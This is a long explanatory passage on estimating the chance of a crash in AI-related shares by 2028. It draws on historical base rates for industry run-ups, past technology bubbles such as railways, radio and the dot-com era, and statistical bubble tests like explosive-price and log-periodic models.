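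They suggest that managers overbuild when investors are enthusiastic and money is cheap, and profits then disappoint. Consistent with this, investment was higher when investor sentiment was stronger, and the heavy investors' later earnings fell further short of analysts' forecasts. Of the thirteen features they tested, only investment passed all their corrections for luck at the strict 5% level. It is also the clearest warning sign in AI, since the four largest American technology companies roughly doubled their capital spending between 2025 and 2026. Volatility may be another. *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Owen Lamont, who had earlier denied that there was a bubble, as saying in June that "the beast of volatility has awakened". But that is one economist's judgement, and the test requires comparing the daily price swings of AI shares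 with those of other shares.

### How firm is 53%?

Forty cases are too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. Chance could plausibly produce 21 crashes in 40 cases if the true rate were anywhere from 37% to 67% (the usual 95% interval). For the largest run-ups, 12 crashes in 15 cases are compatible with true rates from 55% to 93%.

The real uncertainty is greater because the 40 cases are not independent. In 1999 and 2000, software, hardware, electronic equipment, and measuring and control equipment all met the conditions within twelve months of each other as part of one boom, and all four crashed. Automobiles, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities did the same in 1928 and 1929.

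Greenwood and colleagues list the date of every run-up, so the cases can be regrouped. Suppose run-ups belong to the same wave if no more than two years separate each from the next. The 40 then collapse into 14 waves:

- In six waves every industry crashed: 1928–29, 1936–37, 1961, 1972, 1999–2000 and 2007–08.
- In six none did: 1939, 1946, 1954, 1958, 1992 and 2003–05.
- Two were mixed. From 1965 to 1968, two of eight industries crashed, and from 1976 to 1980, three of seven.

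If each mixed wave counts as half a crash, 7 of 14 waves crashed. The rate is still about half, but it now fits true rates from 27% to 73%. Greenwood and colleagues object that a forecaster in 1967 could not have known which later run-ups would belong to the same wave, so they keep all 40 run-ups and adjust their statistical tests instead. This is a fair objection about how to count cases in advance, but the 40 run-ups still provide only 14 separate cases.

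In seven of the nine waves that contained more than one industry, either every industry crashed or none did. If chips, software and data-centre companies all qualify as run-ups in 2026, a forecaster should therefore count them as one case rather than three, and not expect some to crash while the others carry on.

### National markets

William Goetzmann of Yale found much lower crash rates for entire stock markets. In *Bubble Investing* (2015), he used yearly returns, after inflation or in dollars, for 41 national markets between 1900 and 2014. He defined a boom as a doubling of the market and a crash as a halving.

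| | Cases | Halved in the next year | Down by half or more after five years | Doubled after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a doubling in one year | 58 | 6.9% | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| After any year | 3,514 | 2.1% | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| After a doubling over three years | 346 | 4.6% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| After any three years | 3,412 | 2.0% | 8.4% | 17.2% |

A market that doubled in one year was more likely than usual to halve afterward, but even more likely to double again. After a doubling over three years, which is closer to the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s, the risk of halving within five years was barely above normal. Goetzmann concluded that most booms do not end in a crash, and that people overestimate the danger because they remember the ones that did.

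Goetzmann's rate is far below 53%, and three differences explain much of the gap. An industry is less diversified than a country's market, so its price swings more. Goetzmann also counts only falls of at least 50% as crashes, instead of 40%. The biggest difference is that his five-year figure compares the market at the end of the fifth year with its level at the end of the boom, so it leaves out a market that collapsed but recovered to more than half that level.

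For this reason, the 34 crashes behind the 9.8% do not include the American crash of 1929. The market doubled over the three years to the end of 1928 and had lost 60% by the end of 1931, but by the end of 1933 it had recovered to 64% of its 1928 level.

Goetzmann's table of the 58 one-year doublings gives each market's year-end levels for the next five years, so we can apply a rule closer to Greenwood and colleagues'. Twelve of the 58 markets fell at least 40% from a year-end high within two years, and two more are at the 40% threshold after rounding. That is a crash rate of 21% to 24%, at least three times the 6.9% rate of halving in the next year. Monthly data would probably reveal a few more crashes. The definition of a crash therefore accounts for a large part of the gap between the studies. Much of the rest must come from what the studies count and from Greenwood and colleagues' requirement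 that an industry also beat the market by 100 percentage points.

Some of Goetzmann's cases are also poor guides to a technology boom. Most of the one-year doublings happened in emerging markets, and the list of crashes includes Germany after 1940. His sample does have the advantage of including booms that never became famous.

For the American market alone, Goetzmann and colleagues have prices going back to 1792. Over those 232 years, the market stood at double its level of three years earlier in only 65 months. Within five years, it had lost the whole gain after ten of those months and doubled again after seven. The three-year periods for neighbouring months overlap almost entirely, so the 65 may come from a handful of booms. Goetzmann and colleagues call odds calculated from so few cases "anecdote, not evidence".

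### Single companies

A prediction about Nvidia alone needs a different reference class, because one company's shares swing more than an industry's. Stolborg and Greenwood (2025), in *Bubble Beliefs*, studied what experts believed while highly valued American shares surged and then crashed. According to *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (Powell, 2026), a share qualified for their study if it had doubled within a year, its price exceeded five times the company's sales or book value per share, it was still rising that month, and it then lost at least half its price within 24 months. Over 43 years, 5,306 episodes qualified.

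That number is large, but it is not a base rate, because the last condition requires a crash and so every episode ended in one. The episodes can show how shares looked to analysts before they crashed. At the average peak, analysts expected the share to return 52% over the following year, compared with 35% for shares in general, and only 7% of their forecasts were negative.

To learn what distinguishes crashes, a study must also include the shares that surged and did not crash. Powell reports one such result, in which the probability of a 50% crash rose from 67% to 75% when analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth were one standard deviation higher. The 67% is much closer to a usable base rate for a single share that has doubled in a year at an extreme valuation, and it is higher than the 53% for industries even though the fall has to be deeper. In January 2026, by Powell's figures,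 Nvidia traded at 25 to 30 times its sales and the data-analysis company Palantir at more than 125 times, so both easily passed the test for valuation. Whether a share has also doubled in the past year changes from month to month, so a forecaster has to check it on the day of writing.

### Do AI shares meet the threshold?

None of these studies classifies the AI boom. Greenwood and colleagues' run-ups stop in 2012, and Arif and Sul's stop in 2020. Goetzmann and colleagues go up to 2024 but do not name the industries. A forecaster therefore has to apply the three conditions to the AI boom.

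The Nasdaq-100, an index in which the large AI companies weigh heavily, did not meet them. It rose about 55%, well short of doubling, from near 20,000 in early October 2024 to 30,928 in early October 2026. If the rest of the market rose by more than a few per cent over those two years, the index also misses the lowest row in Greenwood and colleagues' table, which is for a 50% rise relative to the market. In that case, the base rate is close to the one for any industry in any two years, which is 14%, or 11% counting only the years since 1970.

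A narrower group, most obviously chip companies, could pass, but one company's rise may not be enough. Suppose Nvidia makes up half of an industry's value and triples, while the other half gains 40%. The industry then gains 120%. If the market gains 40%, the industry beats it by 80 points, which is too little to pass. In the historical run-ups, an average of 61% of an industry's companies had doubled, so those booms were broad.

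The date on which the industry met the conditions matters too. Nvidia's steepest rise came in 2023 and 2024. If the chip industry first met the conditions in the middle of 2024, the two years in which Greenwood and colleagues would look for a crash ended in the middle of 2026. The 53% applied to that period, and it does not apply to 2027 and 2028 unless the industry met the conditions again afterwards. The two-year limit is meant to stop forecasters from extending the period until a crash happens.

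The industry classification, which Fama and French drew up in 1997, has no industry for AI. It puts Nvidia under chips, Microsoft under software and Amazon under retail. The 53% doesn't apply to a hand-picked basket of AI companies, like the ten shares in the complete question set out earlier. Somebody who picks AI companies in 2026 will naturally pick the ones that have risen most, so the basket will pass the threshold more easily than an industry whose members were fixed in advance. One of the ten, CoreWeave, also has no two-year return because it has traded publicly only since March 2025.

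The condition about beating the market creates the opposite problem. Suppose AI companies make up 40% of the market and gain 150% while everything else gains 20%. The whole market gains 72% (0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 20), so the AI companies beat it by only 78 points. They fail the condition partly because their own gains raised the market's return. They beat the other companies by 130 points. A forecaster can report both figures, but Greenwood and colleagues' crash rates are based on the comparison with the whole market.

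Once you have fixed a basket and worked out its two-year return, the return determines the base rate. A basket that has risen by less than 50% relative to the market gets a base rate of 14%. One that has risen by between 50% and 100% gets between 20% and 53%, depending on its return. One that has risen by more than 100% gets 53%, though this figure is uncertain because it rests on only 14 waves. For a fall in the whole American market, Goetzmann's much lower figures are a better starting point. The figures from Greenwood and colleagues cover the two years after the flag, so a prediction with a different deadline needs a conversion.

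The base rate rises once prices have started to fall. Of the 40 run-up industries, 31 dropped at least 20% from a peak within the two years, and 21 of those 31 (68%) went on to lose 40% or more. By 4 December 2026 the Nasdaq-100 was 13% below its early October level. The 68% rate does not apply to it, because it had neither the run-up nor the 20% fall, but would apply to a chip basket that had doubled relative to the market and then fallen 20%.

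## Find a base rate in past technologies

Crash rates after run-ups are calculated without regard to what the companies sell. A forecaster can instead start from the technology and ask how often a major invention has led to a bubble, whatever the related shares had done beforehand. One widely used estimate is about three in four, but that is the answer to a much looser question than "Will AI shares crash by 2028?"

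### Fifty-one innovations

Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They found bubbles in the share prices of the companies behind 37 of them, or 73%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 83%.

Alina Sorescu and her coauthors defined a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a decline, and used statistical tests to find one. They did so because researchers usually identify bubbles by looking back at price swings and seldom link them to particular innovations, Sorescu explains in INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018).

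By this definition, a share can have a bubble without ever trading above its fundamental value. Investors who held the innovators' shares from the start of a bubble to its end did significantly better than the market. Suppose a share climbs from $100 to $300 and then drops to $160, while the market gains 20%. This counts as a bubble even though investors who bought at $100 beat the market by 40 percentage points. Those who bought at $300 lost 47%. So the 73% is only the proportion of innovations whose shares boomed and then fell back.

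Bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, that the public knew more about at launch, or that other products could build on, as apps did on smartphones. AI fits all three descriptions, so its boom and decline could be larger than average. Companies also sold more new shares during bubbles, in proportion to the bubble's size. Sorescu and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit to the companies, but it comes at the expense of people who buy near the top.

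### Four conditions for a bubble

Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, wanted to know why some technologies have bubbles and others don't. They took 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 from research on long economic cycles, so each was on the list for its economic importance and not for its share price. Radio had a boom and bust. Insulin, polyester and the laser did not, although insulin saved many children's lives. Goldfarb and Kirsch concluded that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

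- Nobody knows which companies will profit from the technology, or how. In the early 1920s, department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, while the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast in order to sell radio sets.
- Investors can buy "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend closely on the technology.
- A persuasive story brings investors' beliefs into line. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public.
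- Inexperienced investors can get into the market, and they think they understand the technology because they have seen or used it.

Their best evidence is the arc lamp, because the same invention had a bubble in London but not in Cleveland. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with twelve of his lamps in 1879. The city's business elite financed his company through personal connections, and its shares hardly traded. In London, a company set up to sell Brush's system in Britain became part of a boom in electrical shares. New electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May the London Brush company's shares lost £600,000 of value in three days. London's stock exchange listed small companies and settled trades only every two weeks, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and sell them before paying.

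A comparison of two cities can't rule out other explanations. British lighting companies also received local monopolies, which may have made them more attractive to speculators. But the lamps were the same in both cities, so the comparison is a good reason to think that easy access to shares matters.

### Do the four conditions fit AI, and do they predict anything?

AI easily meets three of the conditions. Most of the profit could end up with chip designers, cloud companies, AI developers or the businesses that use AI. Investors can buy shares in CoreWeave and, since November 2026, in Anthropic, whereas earlier they could only buy shares in companies such as Microsoft that do much else besides AI. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave investors a shared story, as the stock-market debut of the browser company Netscape did in 1995.

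The fourth condition is probably met. People have taken up chatbots much faster than earlier computing innovations, according to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), and Goldfarb and Kirsch expect people to invest in things they use. But chatbot users don't necessarily buy shares, so a forecaster would have to check whether the number of new small investors has risen.

Analysts could have measured some of these conditions at the time. Goldfarb and Kirsch estimated how many households owned shares and how many months an average worker had to work to buy one. Pure plays are also easy to count. Uncertainty and the strength of a story are harder to judge once you know how things turned out. In mid-1879 investors would pay only $50 for $100 shares in the National Bell Telephone Company. Within months, after the company settled its dispute with Western Union, the last of those shares sold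 for $600. Someone scoring the telephone's story in the summer of 1879 would probably have called it weak, a score that is hard to give in hindsight.

Goldfarb and Kirsch also call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices were investing and people told identifiable stories about the technology. This makes their explanation partly circular, because novices and stories are both causes of bubbles and part of the definition. Suppose people told such stories about 40 technologies, 20 of which had a boom and bust, and novices invested in half of those 20 and in half of the other 20. Novices would then have no connection with booms and busts. Yet "bubbles" would have happened in 10 of the 20 technologies with novices and in none of the 20 without them. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting a boom and bust instead of a bubble, because a boom and bust can be identified from prices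 alone.

After fixing their scheme, Goldfarb and Kirsch applied it to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic surgery. This was a fairer test than applying it to the original 58, because they could no longer adjust the conditions to fit the cases. It still wasn't a forecast, since the internet boom had ended long before. They also discuss technologies for which the theory predicted a bubble but none occurred.

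They don't regard any of the conditions as necessary or sufficient, although their university advertised the book, in Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash*, as a way to predict the next crash. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, Goldfarb says that a bubble bursts when the uncertainty is resolved in a way that makes the story untenable. That is plausible, but forecasters can't use it to date a crash. AI already met most of the conditions in 2023, but a prediction made then of a crash within two years would have failed.

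Several people could test the scheme by independently scoring a list of current technologies, such as AI, quantum computers, humanoid robots and small nuclear reactors, and publishing the scores now. After ten years, anyone could check whether shares in the high-scoring technologies had boomed and crashed more often than shares in the others.

### Railways: a useful network with poor returns

Parliament approved more than 9,000 miles of railway in the 1840s, according to Pellon's blog essay *The Conflation Problem* (2026), which puts the investment at £200 million, or half of Britain's GDP. The GDP figure compares several years of spending with one year's output. Even so, Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate that the boom was several times as big as the dot-com bubble, relative to the size of the economy. The railway bubble burst in 1847, but the British kept using the railways.

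The owners of a useful network can earn a poor return because they keep only part of the benefit. Suppose a railway line costs £1 million to build and is worth £150,000 a year to the country in saved time and cheaper freight. A rival line then opens nearby and fares drop, so the owners earn only £30,000 of that. The country gets a 15% return and the owners get 3%. If investors require 8% and expect no growth, the line is worth £375,000 to them, less than half of what it cost.

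Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, reports that corporate research earns society a return several times higher than the innovating company's own. AI companies could end up in the same position if competition keeps forcing their prices down.

EconoFact describes how American railways borrowed heavily to build new lines until they were selling more bonds than investors wanted. Many went bankrupt, one of New York's biggest banks failed with them, and the financial panic of 1873 followed.

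### Radio: a technology crash inside a general crash

RCA's share price rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell 97% to $15 in 1932. Adjusted for dividends, it did not recover until the 1960s. By then RCA earned most of its money from television.

But nearly every share fell in the Great Depression. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 89% between September 1929 and July 1932. If RCA had fallen only as far as the index, it would have ended at about $60, still above its 1926 price. It ended at about $15. So RCA's fall meets both the 40% threshold and the stricter test of a fall relative to a broad index.

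The 1920s boom extended to electrification, cars, aircraft and films, according to *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2025). A researcher who lists each technology separately can count five bubbles in one boom and one depression. The 51 innovations therefore amount to fewer than 51 independent cases, just as the 40 industry run-ups amounted to about 14.

### The internet and fibre: real demand at the wrong time

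On the day Netscape went public in August 1995, the Nasdaq Composite index closed at 1,005. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by September 2002, a loss of 77%. Adjusted for inflation, it did not regain its peak until January 2018.

In February 2000, the online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. That was 257 times its 1999 revenue of $30 million, which was about what Toys "R" Us took in a day. eToys closed in March 2001, when its shares were trading at nine cents. People did start buying toys online, as eToys had expected, but later and mostly from other companies. At its highest value in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which is expensive but much less so than eToys was.

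Telecommunications companies made a similar mistake with fibre-optic cable. Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling roughly once a year. A company that laid enough cable for a year's growth at the faster rate would have capacity for 12.5 times its current traffic, which would take more than three and a half years to fill at the true rate. Enough cable for two years' growth would take more than seven years to fill.

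A company that built with its own money can wait for customers, but one that borrowed has to pay interest on empty cable from the start and may go bankrupt before they arrive. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt in 2002. Equipment makers had also lent customers the money to buy their products, so the losses spread to them. An AI forecaster should therefore ask how the builders paid as well as how fast demand is growing. The source of the money matters most for companies that rent out computing power, some of which rely much more on debt than the four largest spenders on data centres do.

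### People who bought at the top

The UBS Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026 is the best evidence that a bubble is not a disaster for everyone who buys. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026) summarises it. Over 29 years, American technology shares returned 14.1% a year, compared with 10.0% for the whole American market. At those rates, $100 grows to about $4,600 in technology and $1,600 in the market. Even people who bought technology shares in March 2000, just before the crash, were ahead of the market by the end of 2025.

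These returns depend on the price at the end of 2025, and people disagree about whether that price was too high. This matters little for investors who bought 29 years ago. If technology shares lost 40% of their end-of-2025 value, those investors would still have earned about 12% a year. Investors who bought in March 2000 had a smaller lead, and a fall of that size could wipe it out.

Technology investors as a group also did well partly because the companies in the sector kept changing. Someone who held a technology index after 2000 eventually owned companies such as Google, which had not yet gone public at the peak, while eToys shareholders lost their whole investment. So the Yearbook's result supports buying the whole sector and holding it for 25 years much more than it supports buying a handful of AI companies.

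Railways made up 63% of the American stock market in 1900 and make up about 1% today, yet railway shares have beaten the market since 1900. The Yearbook concludes that investors can be too enthusiastic about new industries and too gloomy about old ones, and that it is dangerous to assume they always err in the same direction.

### Which technologies get onto the list

Lists of major innovations are made up of the ones people remember, and a boom makes a technology easier to remember. Sorescu and colleagues found that better-known innovations were more likely to have a bubble, which could be because publicity attracts buyers. Whatever the reason, a list of famous innovations will overstate the rate for innovations in general. Suppose 149 others looked just as promising at launch and 20% of them had bubbles. That adds about 30 bubbles to the 37, and the rate drops from 73% to about a third.

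The bias can also run the other way. A technology whose shares soared before it failed completely may never appear on a list of major innovations, so its bubble goes uncounted. There is no good way to tell which error is larger without a list made before anyone knew the outcomes.

Even careful researchers have to choose which innovations to count. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the same research, covered 16 "epochal" innovations. The 2018 version covered 51 "major" ones.

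The list also depends on which technologies had share prices. Private investors financed many important technologies, such as Brush's lamps in Cleveland, and diversified companies developed others, so these technologies had no share price of their own that could show a bubble. Counting them as technologies without a bubble gives a lower base rate than leaving them out. The higher rate is more relevant to AI because AI companies have traded shares.

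Wang and Chen add that AI differs from railways, dot-com companies and cryptocurrencies in its supply chain, how it makes money and its ties to established institutions. That is a fair reason to be cautious with any of these rates. But people who bought eToys shares also thought they were investing in something different, and every new technology differs from earlier ones in some way.

### A bubble at some point, or a crash by a date

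A study of 48 American industries from 1926 to 2006, summarised by the investment research service CXO Advisory, found an average of two bubbles per industry. A typical bubble lasted about 30 months, so the average industry spent about five of the eighty years, or 6% of the time, in a bubble. A forecaster could therefore truthfully describe bubbles as normal over eighty years or as rare at any given time.

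| Reference class | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 51 major innovations, 1825–2000 | A boom and decline in the innovators' shares at some point | 73% |
| 48 American industries, 1926–2006 | Share of the time that the average industry spent in a bubble | about 6% |
| American industries that had doubled and far outpaced the market | A 40% fall within two years | 53% |
| Any American industry | A 40% fall in a two-year period | 14% |

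The 73% can't be compared directly with the two rates at the bottom, because it has no deadline. Suppose it covered the first 20 years after an innovation's launch, and the chance of a bubble starting, if none had started yet, was the same every year. That chance would be 6.3% a year, or about 12% over two years. If the 73% covered only the first five years, the chance would be 23% a year, or 41% over two years. The 73% is therefore compatible with AI shares being either fairly safe or very risky until the end of 2028.

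It is also unclear which date to count from. Researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s, and most investors noticed it after November 2022. The rate doesn't depend on whether a bubble has already come and gone, either. Telephone shares surged at least twice. After the 1879 surge, they climbed from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884. Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether that was a bubble, although the fall meets the 40% test for a crash. By 1889 the price was back above $200.

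AI shares had risen fast and then fallen by December 2026. If "bubble" is defined loosely enough, AI may already be one of the 73%, and then the figure can't help predict whether a bigger fall will follow.

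## Read statistical tests and press indicators

Base rates describe what happened to other assets, but researchers have also looked for a bubble in AI itself by running statistical tests on share prices and having computers score newspaper articles. In 2026 their results ranged from no bubble in the Nasdaq index to a 97% probability of one in AI. Much of that gap arises because the methods measure different things, so a forecaster has to know how a method works before using its result.

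### How an explosive-price test works

An explosive-price test checks whether a price's growth is self-reinforcing rather than random. In 2011 Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu published the test that most later work builds on.

The test starts with a regression, which fits a line through past data. Here the line links each price to the one before:

$$x_t = \mu + \delta x_{t-1} + u_t$$

*x* is the price on day *t*, *μ* is a constant and *u* is that day's random shock. Analysts usually add the last few price changes to the equation to absorb short-lived patterns. If *δ* equals 1, the price wanders at random. If *δ* is below 1, the price tends to return to an average. If *δ* is above 1, economists call the price explosive, because the higher it gets, the larger its next expected rise.

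The analyst estimates *δ* from an initial stretch of data, then adds one day at a time and re-estimates it until reaching the latest price. After each estimate, the analyst multiplies *δ* − 1 by the number of observations to get the test statistic. An explosive episode starts when the statistic rises above a threshold and ends when it drops below a threshold.

This example uses ten weeks of invented prices to show the steps, but a real test needs at least a hundred observations. The share starts at 100, and its weekly closing prices are 102, 103, 101, 100, 101, 103, 106, 111, 119 and 131.

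| Weeks used | Latest price | Estimated *δ* | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 103 | 0.05 | −5.7 |
| 7 | 106 | 0.74 | −1.9 |
| 8 | 111 | 1.50 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 119 | 1.67 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 131 | 1.63 | 6.3 |

Until week 7 the early fluctuations dominate and the estimate stays below 1. In week 8 it jumps to 1.50, so the analyst dates the start of the episode to that week. If the price then drops to 120 in week 11, the estimate falls to 0.87 and the episode ends, although the share still costs more than it did when the episode began.

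### Two versions of the test, applied to AI

Sarkar and Wells ran the 2011 test and their own version of it on the daily prices of twelve shares: Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir. By the 2011 test, ten of the eleven shares with enough history were explosive in 2018–2020, and eleven of the twelve were in 2022–2026. The test gave the same result for almost every share in both periods, so it can't help anyone decide whether the AI boom is unusual.

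The 2011 version has a very low threshold, which Sarkar and Wells give as log(log *n*)/100, where *n* is the number of observations. For 1,000 days that is 0.02, so an estimate of *δ* only just above 1 is enough to cross it. The 2011 version also assumes that the typical size of a share's daily swings stays the same. When the swings grow, a few large rises in a row can look like self-reinforcing growth. The 2011 version finds such growth in Nvidia's shares between June and November 2023, but Sarkar and Wells attribute that result to a burst of volatility.

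To set a better threshold, they simulated thousands of random price series with changing volatility and no bubble, and found the level that only 10% of the series exceeded, which was roughly log(*n*)/10, or 0.69 for 1,000 days. Because daily prices are noisy, they date the start of an episode only if the statistic stays above the threshold for two months.

This version is far more selective. Only Tesla's shares were explosive in 2018–2020. In 2022–2026, six of the twelve were: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. The episodes at TSMC (from September 2025), Alphabet and Micron (both from October 2025) were still running when the data ended in spring 2026. Nvidia's had ended in 2024. The Nasdaq index had no episode between 2020 and 2026, even though it roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025.

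Sarkar and Wells reject the older test's results partly because they find it economically implausible that nearly every share was in a bubble. That is a weak reason, since the test is meant to identify which shares were in bubbles. Somebody who thinks the whole sector has been too expensive since 2018 would not find those results implausible. Their simulations are better evidence. When they added explosive episodes to artificial prices, their version detected more of them than the older one in every set-up they tried.

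### When is an episode over?

Nvidia's share price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to a peak of $147 in November 2024, two months after the date Sarkar and Wells give for the collapse of its explosive episode. By March 2026 the price was above $180, so somebody who sold when the episode ended would have missed the later rise.

So an episode ends when growth stops feeding on itself, as in week 11 of the example. The price need not fall far or stay down. Sarkar and Wells also use a higher threshold for the end of an episode than for its start: log(*n*)/2, or 3.45 for 1,000 days. They argue that a price behaves differently once it has been through an explosive phase. That is reasonable, but it means the statistic can fall from 5 to 3 and end the episode while still four times as high as the level needed to start one. For example, Nvidia's shares pass the test for 2022–2026 as a whole, although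 their episode had ended in 2024.

The method can also find only one episode per share, so Sarkar and Wells could not have recorded a second one for Nvidia however fast its price rose later. In 2015, Phillips, Shuping Shi and Yu published an extension that can find several by varying the first day of the window as well as the last. Sarkar and Wells also give inconsistent dates for Nvidia's episode, putting it between November 2023 and September 2024 in one place and between January and August 2024 in others.

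The start date needs as much care, because an explosive episode can begin years before the price is too high, if it ever gets too high. Their version dates the dot-com boom from April 1995 to September 2000, six months after the Nasdaq Composite's peak. The index closed at 1,005 in August 1995, and its lowest close after the crash was 1,114, in October 2002. Anyone who bought soon after the start and held through the crash still had a gain, before inflation.

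### False alarms and missed bubbles

With a 10% threshold, one share in ten will on average trigger an alarm by luck, even if there are no bubbles. Twelve shares would produce an average of 1.2 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²) if the shares move independently. The single alarm in 2018–2020, for Tesla, is therefore about what luck alone would produce among eleven shares.

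Six alarms out of twelve are unlikely to be luck. If the shares were independent, the chance of six or more by luck would be about 1 in 2,000. But five of the six companies make chips or AI software, and their shares tend to rise together, so one surge across the sector could set off several alarms. The six are therefore better treated as one or two pieces of evidence.

Sarkar and Wells also calculated a 95% confidence interval for *δ* for each share. Only Micron's interval lay entirely above 1. For most of the others, including some with an episode, the data are also compatible with a random walk. The finding about Alphabet and TSMC depends on accepting a 10% risk of a false alarm for each share.

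The test can also miss real bubbles, which matters for the Nasdaq result. In the simulations, the new version detected 98% of explosive episodes that began a fifth of the way through the data and lasted until the middle, but only 64% of those that began halfway through and lasted for 15% of the data. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a little under halfway through a sample that runs from 2020 to early 2026. If an AI bubble in the Nasdaq index started then, the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of missing it. The result is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a bubble in the whole index, and it does little to rule out a bubble in a handful of shares.

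The simulations also show that the estimated dates can be far off. In one of the hardest cases, with weak self-reinforcement, the true episode ran from day 500 to day 650 of a 1,000-day sample. On average, the estimated episode ran from day 397 to day 440, ending 60 days before the true one began.

### Explosive profits or explosive hope

A company whose profits grow at a steady rate also has an explosive price. If profits compound at 25% a year for four years and investors always pay 20 times profits, the price also compounds at 25% a year. That is about 0.09% a trading day, so *δ* is 1.0009. After 1,000 days the statistic is 0.9, above the threshold of 0.69. A perfectly smooth series would cross the threshold if it grew faster than about 19% a year. Random swings usually lower the estimate, so a real share has to grow faster than that, but the test still responds in the same way whether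 profits or hopes drive the price.

Sarkar and Wells count it as a success that the dates of Nvidia's episode match company news. The episode began after a surprisingly good earnings report in November 2023, intensified after the next report in February 2024, and ended after the August 2024 report, when analysts stopped raising their forecasts so quickly. But the price would also follow earnings reports if investors were valuing the company's profits correctly. The match shows that the test detects real changes in price growth, but it is not evidence of overpricing and, if anything, is evidence against it.

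Later events have not settled the question either. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, reports that Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October 2026, after its search advertising grew more slowly than investors expected. The fall could be the end of the episode that Sarkar and Wells had found still running, or it could reflect a worse outlook for profits.

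One remedy is to run the test on profits or dividends as well as on the price. Phillips, Wu and Yu did this for the Nasdaq in the 1990s and found that prices were explosive and dividends were not. Another is to test the price divided by a measure of value. Wang and Chen propose a measure called residual exuberance, the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of an estimated fundamental value. For the $200 share that was worth $115, this is 0.55. If it keeps rising, investors are paying more and more for the same prospects. But the analyst must estimate the fundamental value, which brings back the joint-hypothesis problem that the explosive-price test had seemed to avoid.

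Whether a share looks expensive can depend on which measure of profit is used. Suppose a company earned $1 a share in each of eight years, then $3, then $5, and analysts expect $6 next year. At a price of $100, the share costs about 17 times expected earnings but 62 times its average earnings over the past ten years. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn, shows a similar split in the market. By 20 November, prices had fallen a lot relative to expected earnings, especially for the seven largest technology companies, but the S&P 500 was still very expensive relative to ten years of earnings.

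Both price-to-earnings ratios can mislead. Analysts' earnings forecasts tend to be most optimistic near a peak. A ten-year average includes a company's old, lower earnings even if the company has permanently become more profitable. Past profits can also depend on the boom. Nvidia's, for example, come largely from other companies' spending on data centres. If those companies cut that spending, Nvidia's profits and share price will fall together, and a test on the ratio between them may never have signalled a bubble.

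Still, these tests can produce evidence against a bubble. A forecaster could divide the price of the ten-share basket in the complete question earlier by the companies' combined profits over the last four quarters, then run Sarkar and Wells's version of the test on both the price and the ratio every month until the end of 2027. If only the price is explosive, profits account for the rise and the case for overpricing becomes weaker. If the ratio is explosive too, the case becomes stronger. The forecaster should publish the threshold and the profit measure beforehand, because changing either could change the result.

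### Log-periodic models

A second family of methods tries to predict when a boom will end. The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues developed log-periodic power law models, or LPPL, on the theory that investors who copy one another push a price up faster and faster, with swings that come closer and closer together, until a critical date after which the growth cannot continue. The formula for the logarithm of the price *p* is

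$$\ln p(t) = A + B(t_c - t)^m + C(t_c - t)^m \cos\big(\omega \ln(t_c - t) - \phi\big)$$

where *t_c* is the critical date, *B* is negative and *m* lies between 0 and 1. The first two terms give the accelerating rise and the third gives the swings. The analyst has to estimate seven numbers from one price history, so quite different values can fit almost equally well, and *t_c* often moves as new prices come in. Wang and Chen warn that these models need careful calibration. The record of forecasts made in advance is mixed. In September 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that American shares would rally briefly and then decline until the first half of 2004, but a long recovery began in March 2003. In July 2009 Sornette's group predicted that the boom in Chinese shares would turn between 17 and 27 July. The main Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value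 by the end of that month, which was an impressive forecast. A handful of such cases can't establish a success rate. An LPPL model has the same blind spot as the other price tests, since it can fit a price that accelerates because profits do. Its advantage is that it produces a date. If the price passes *t_c* and neither crashes nor stops accelerating, the forecast was wrong, provided that nobody re-estimates the date.

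### What 170 years of *The Economist* can tell a forecaster

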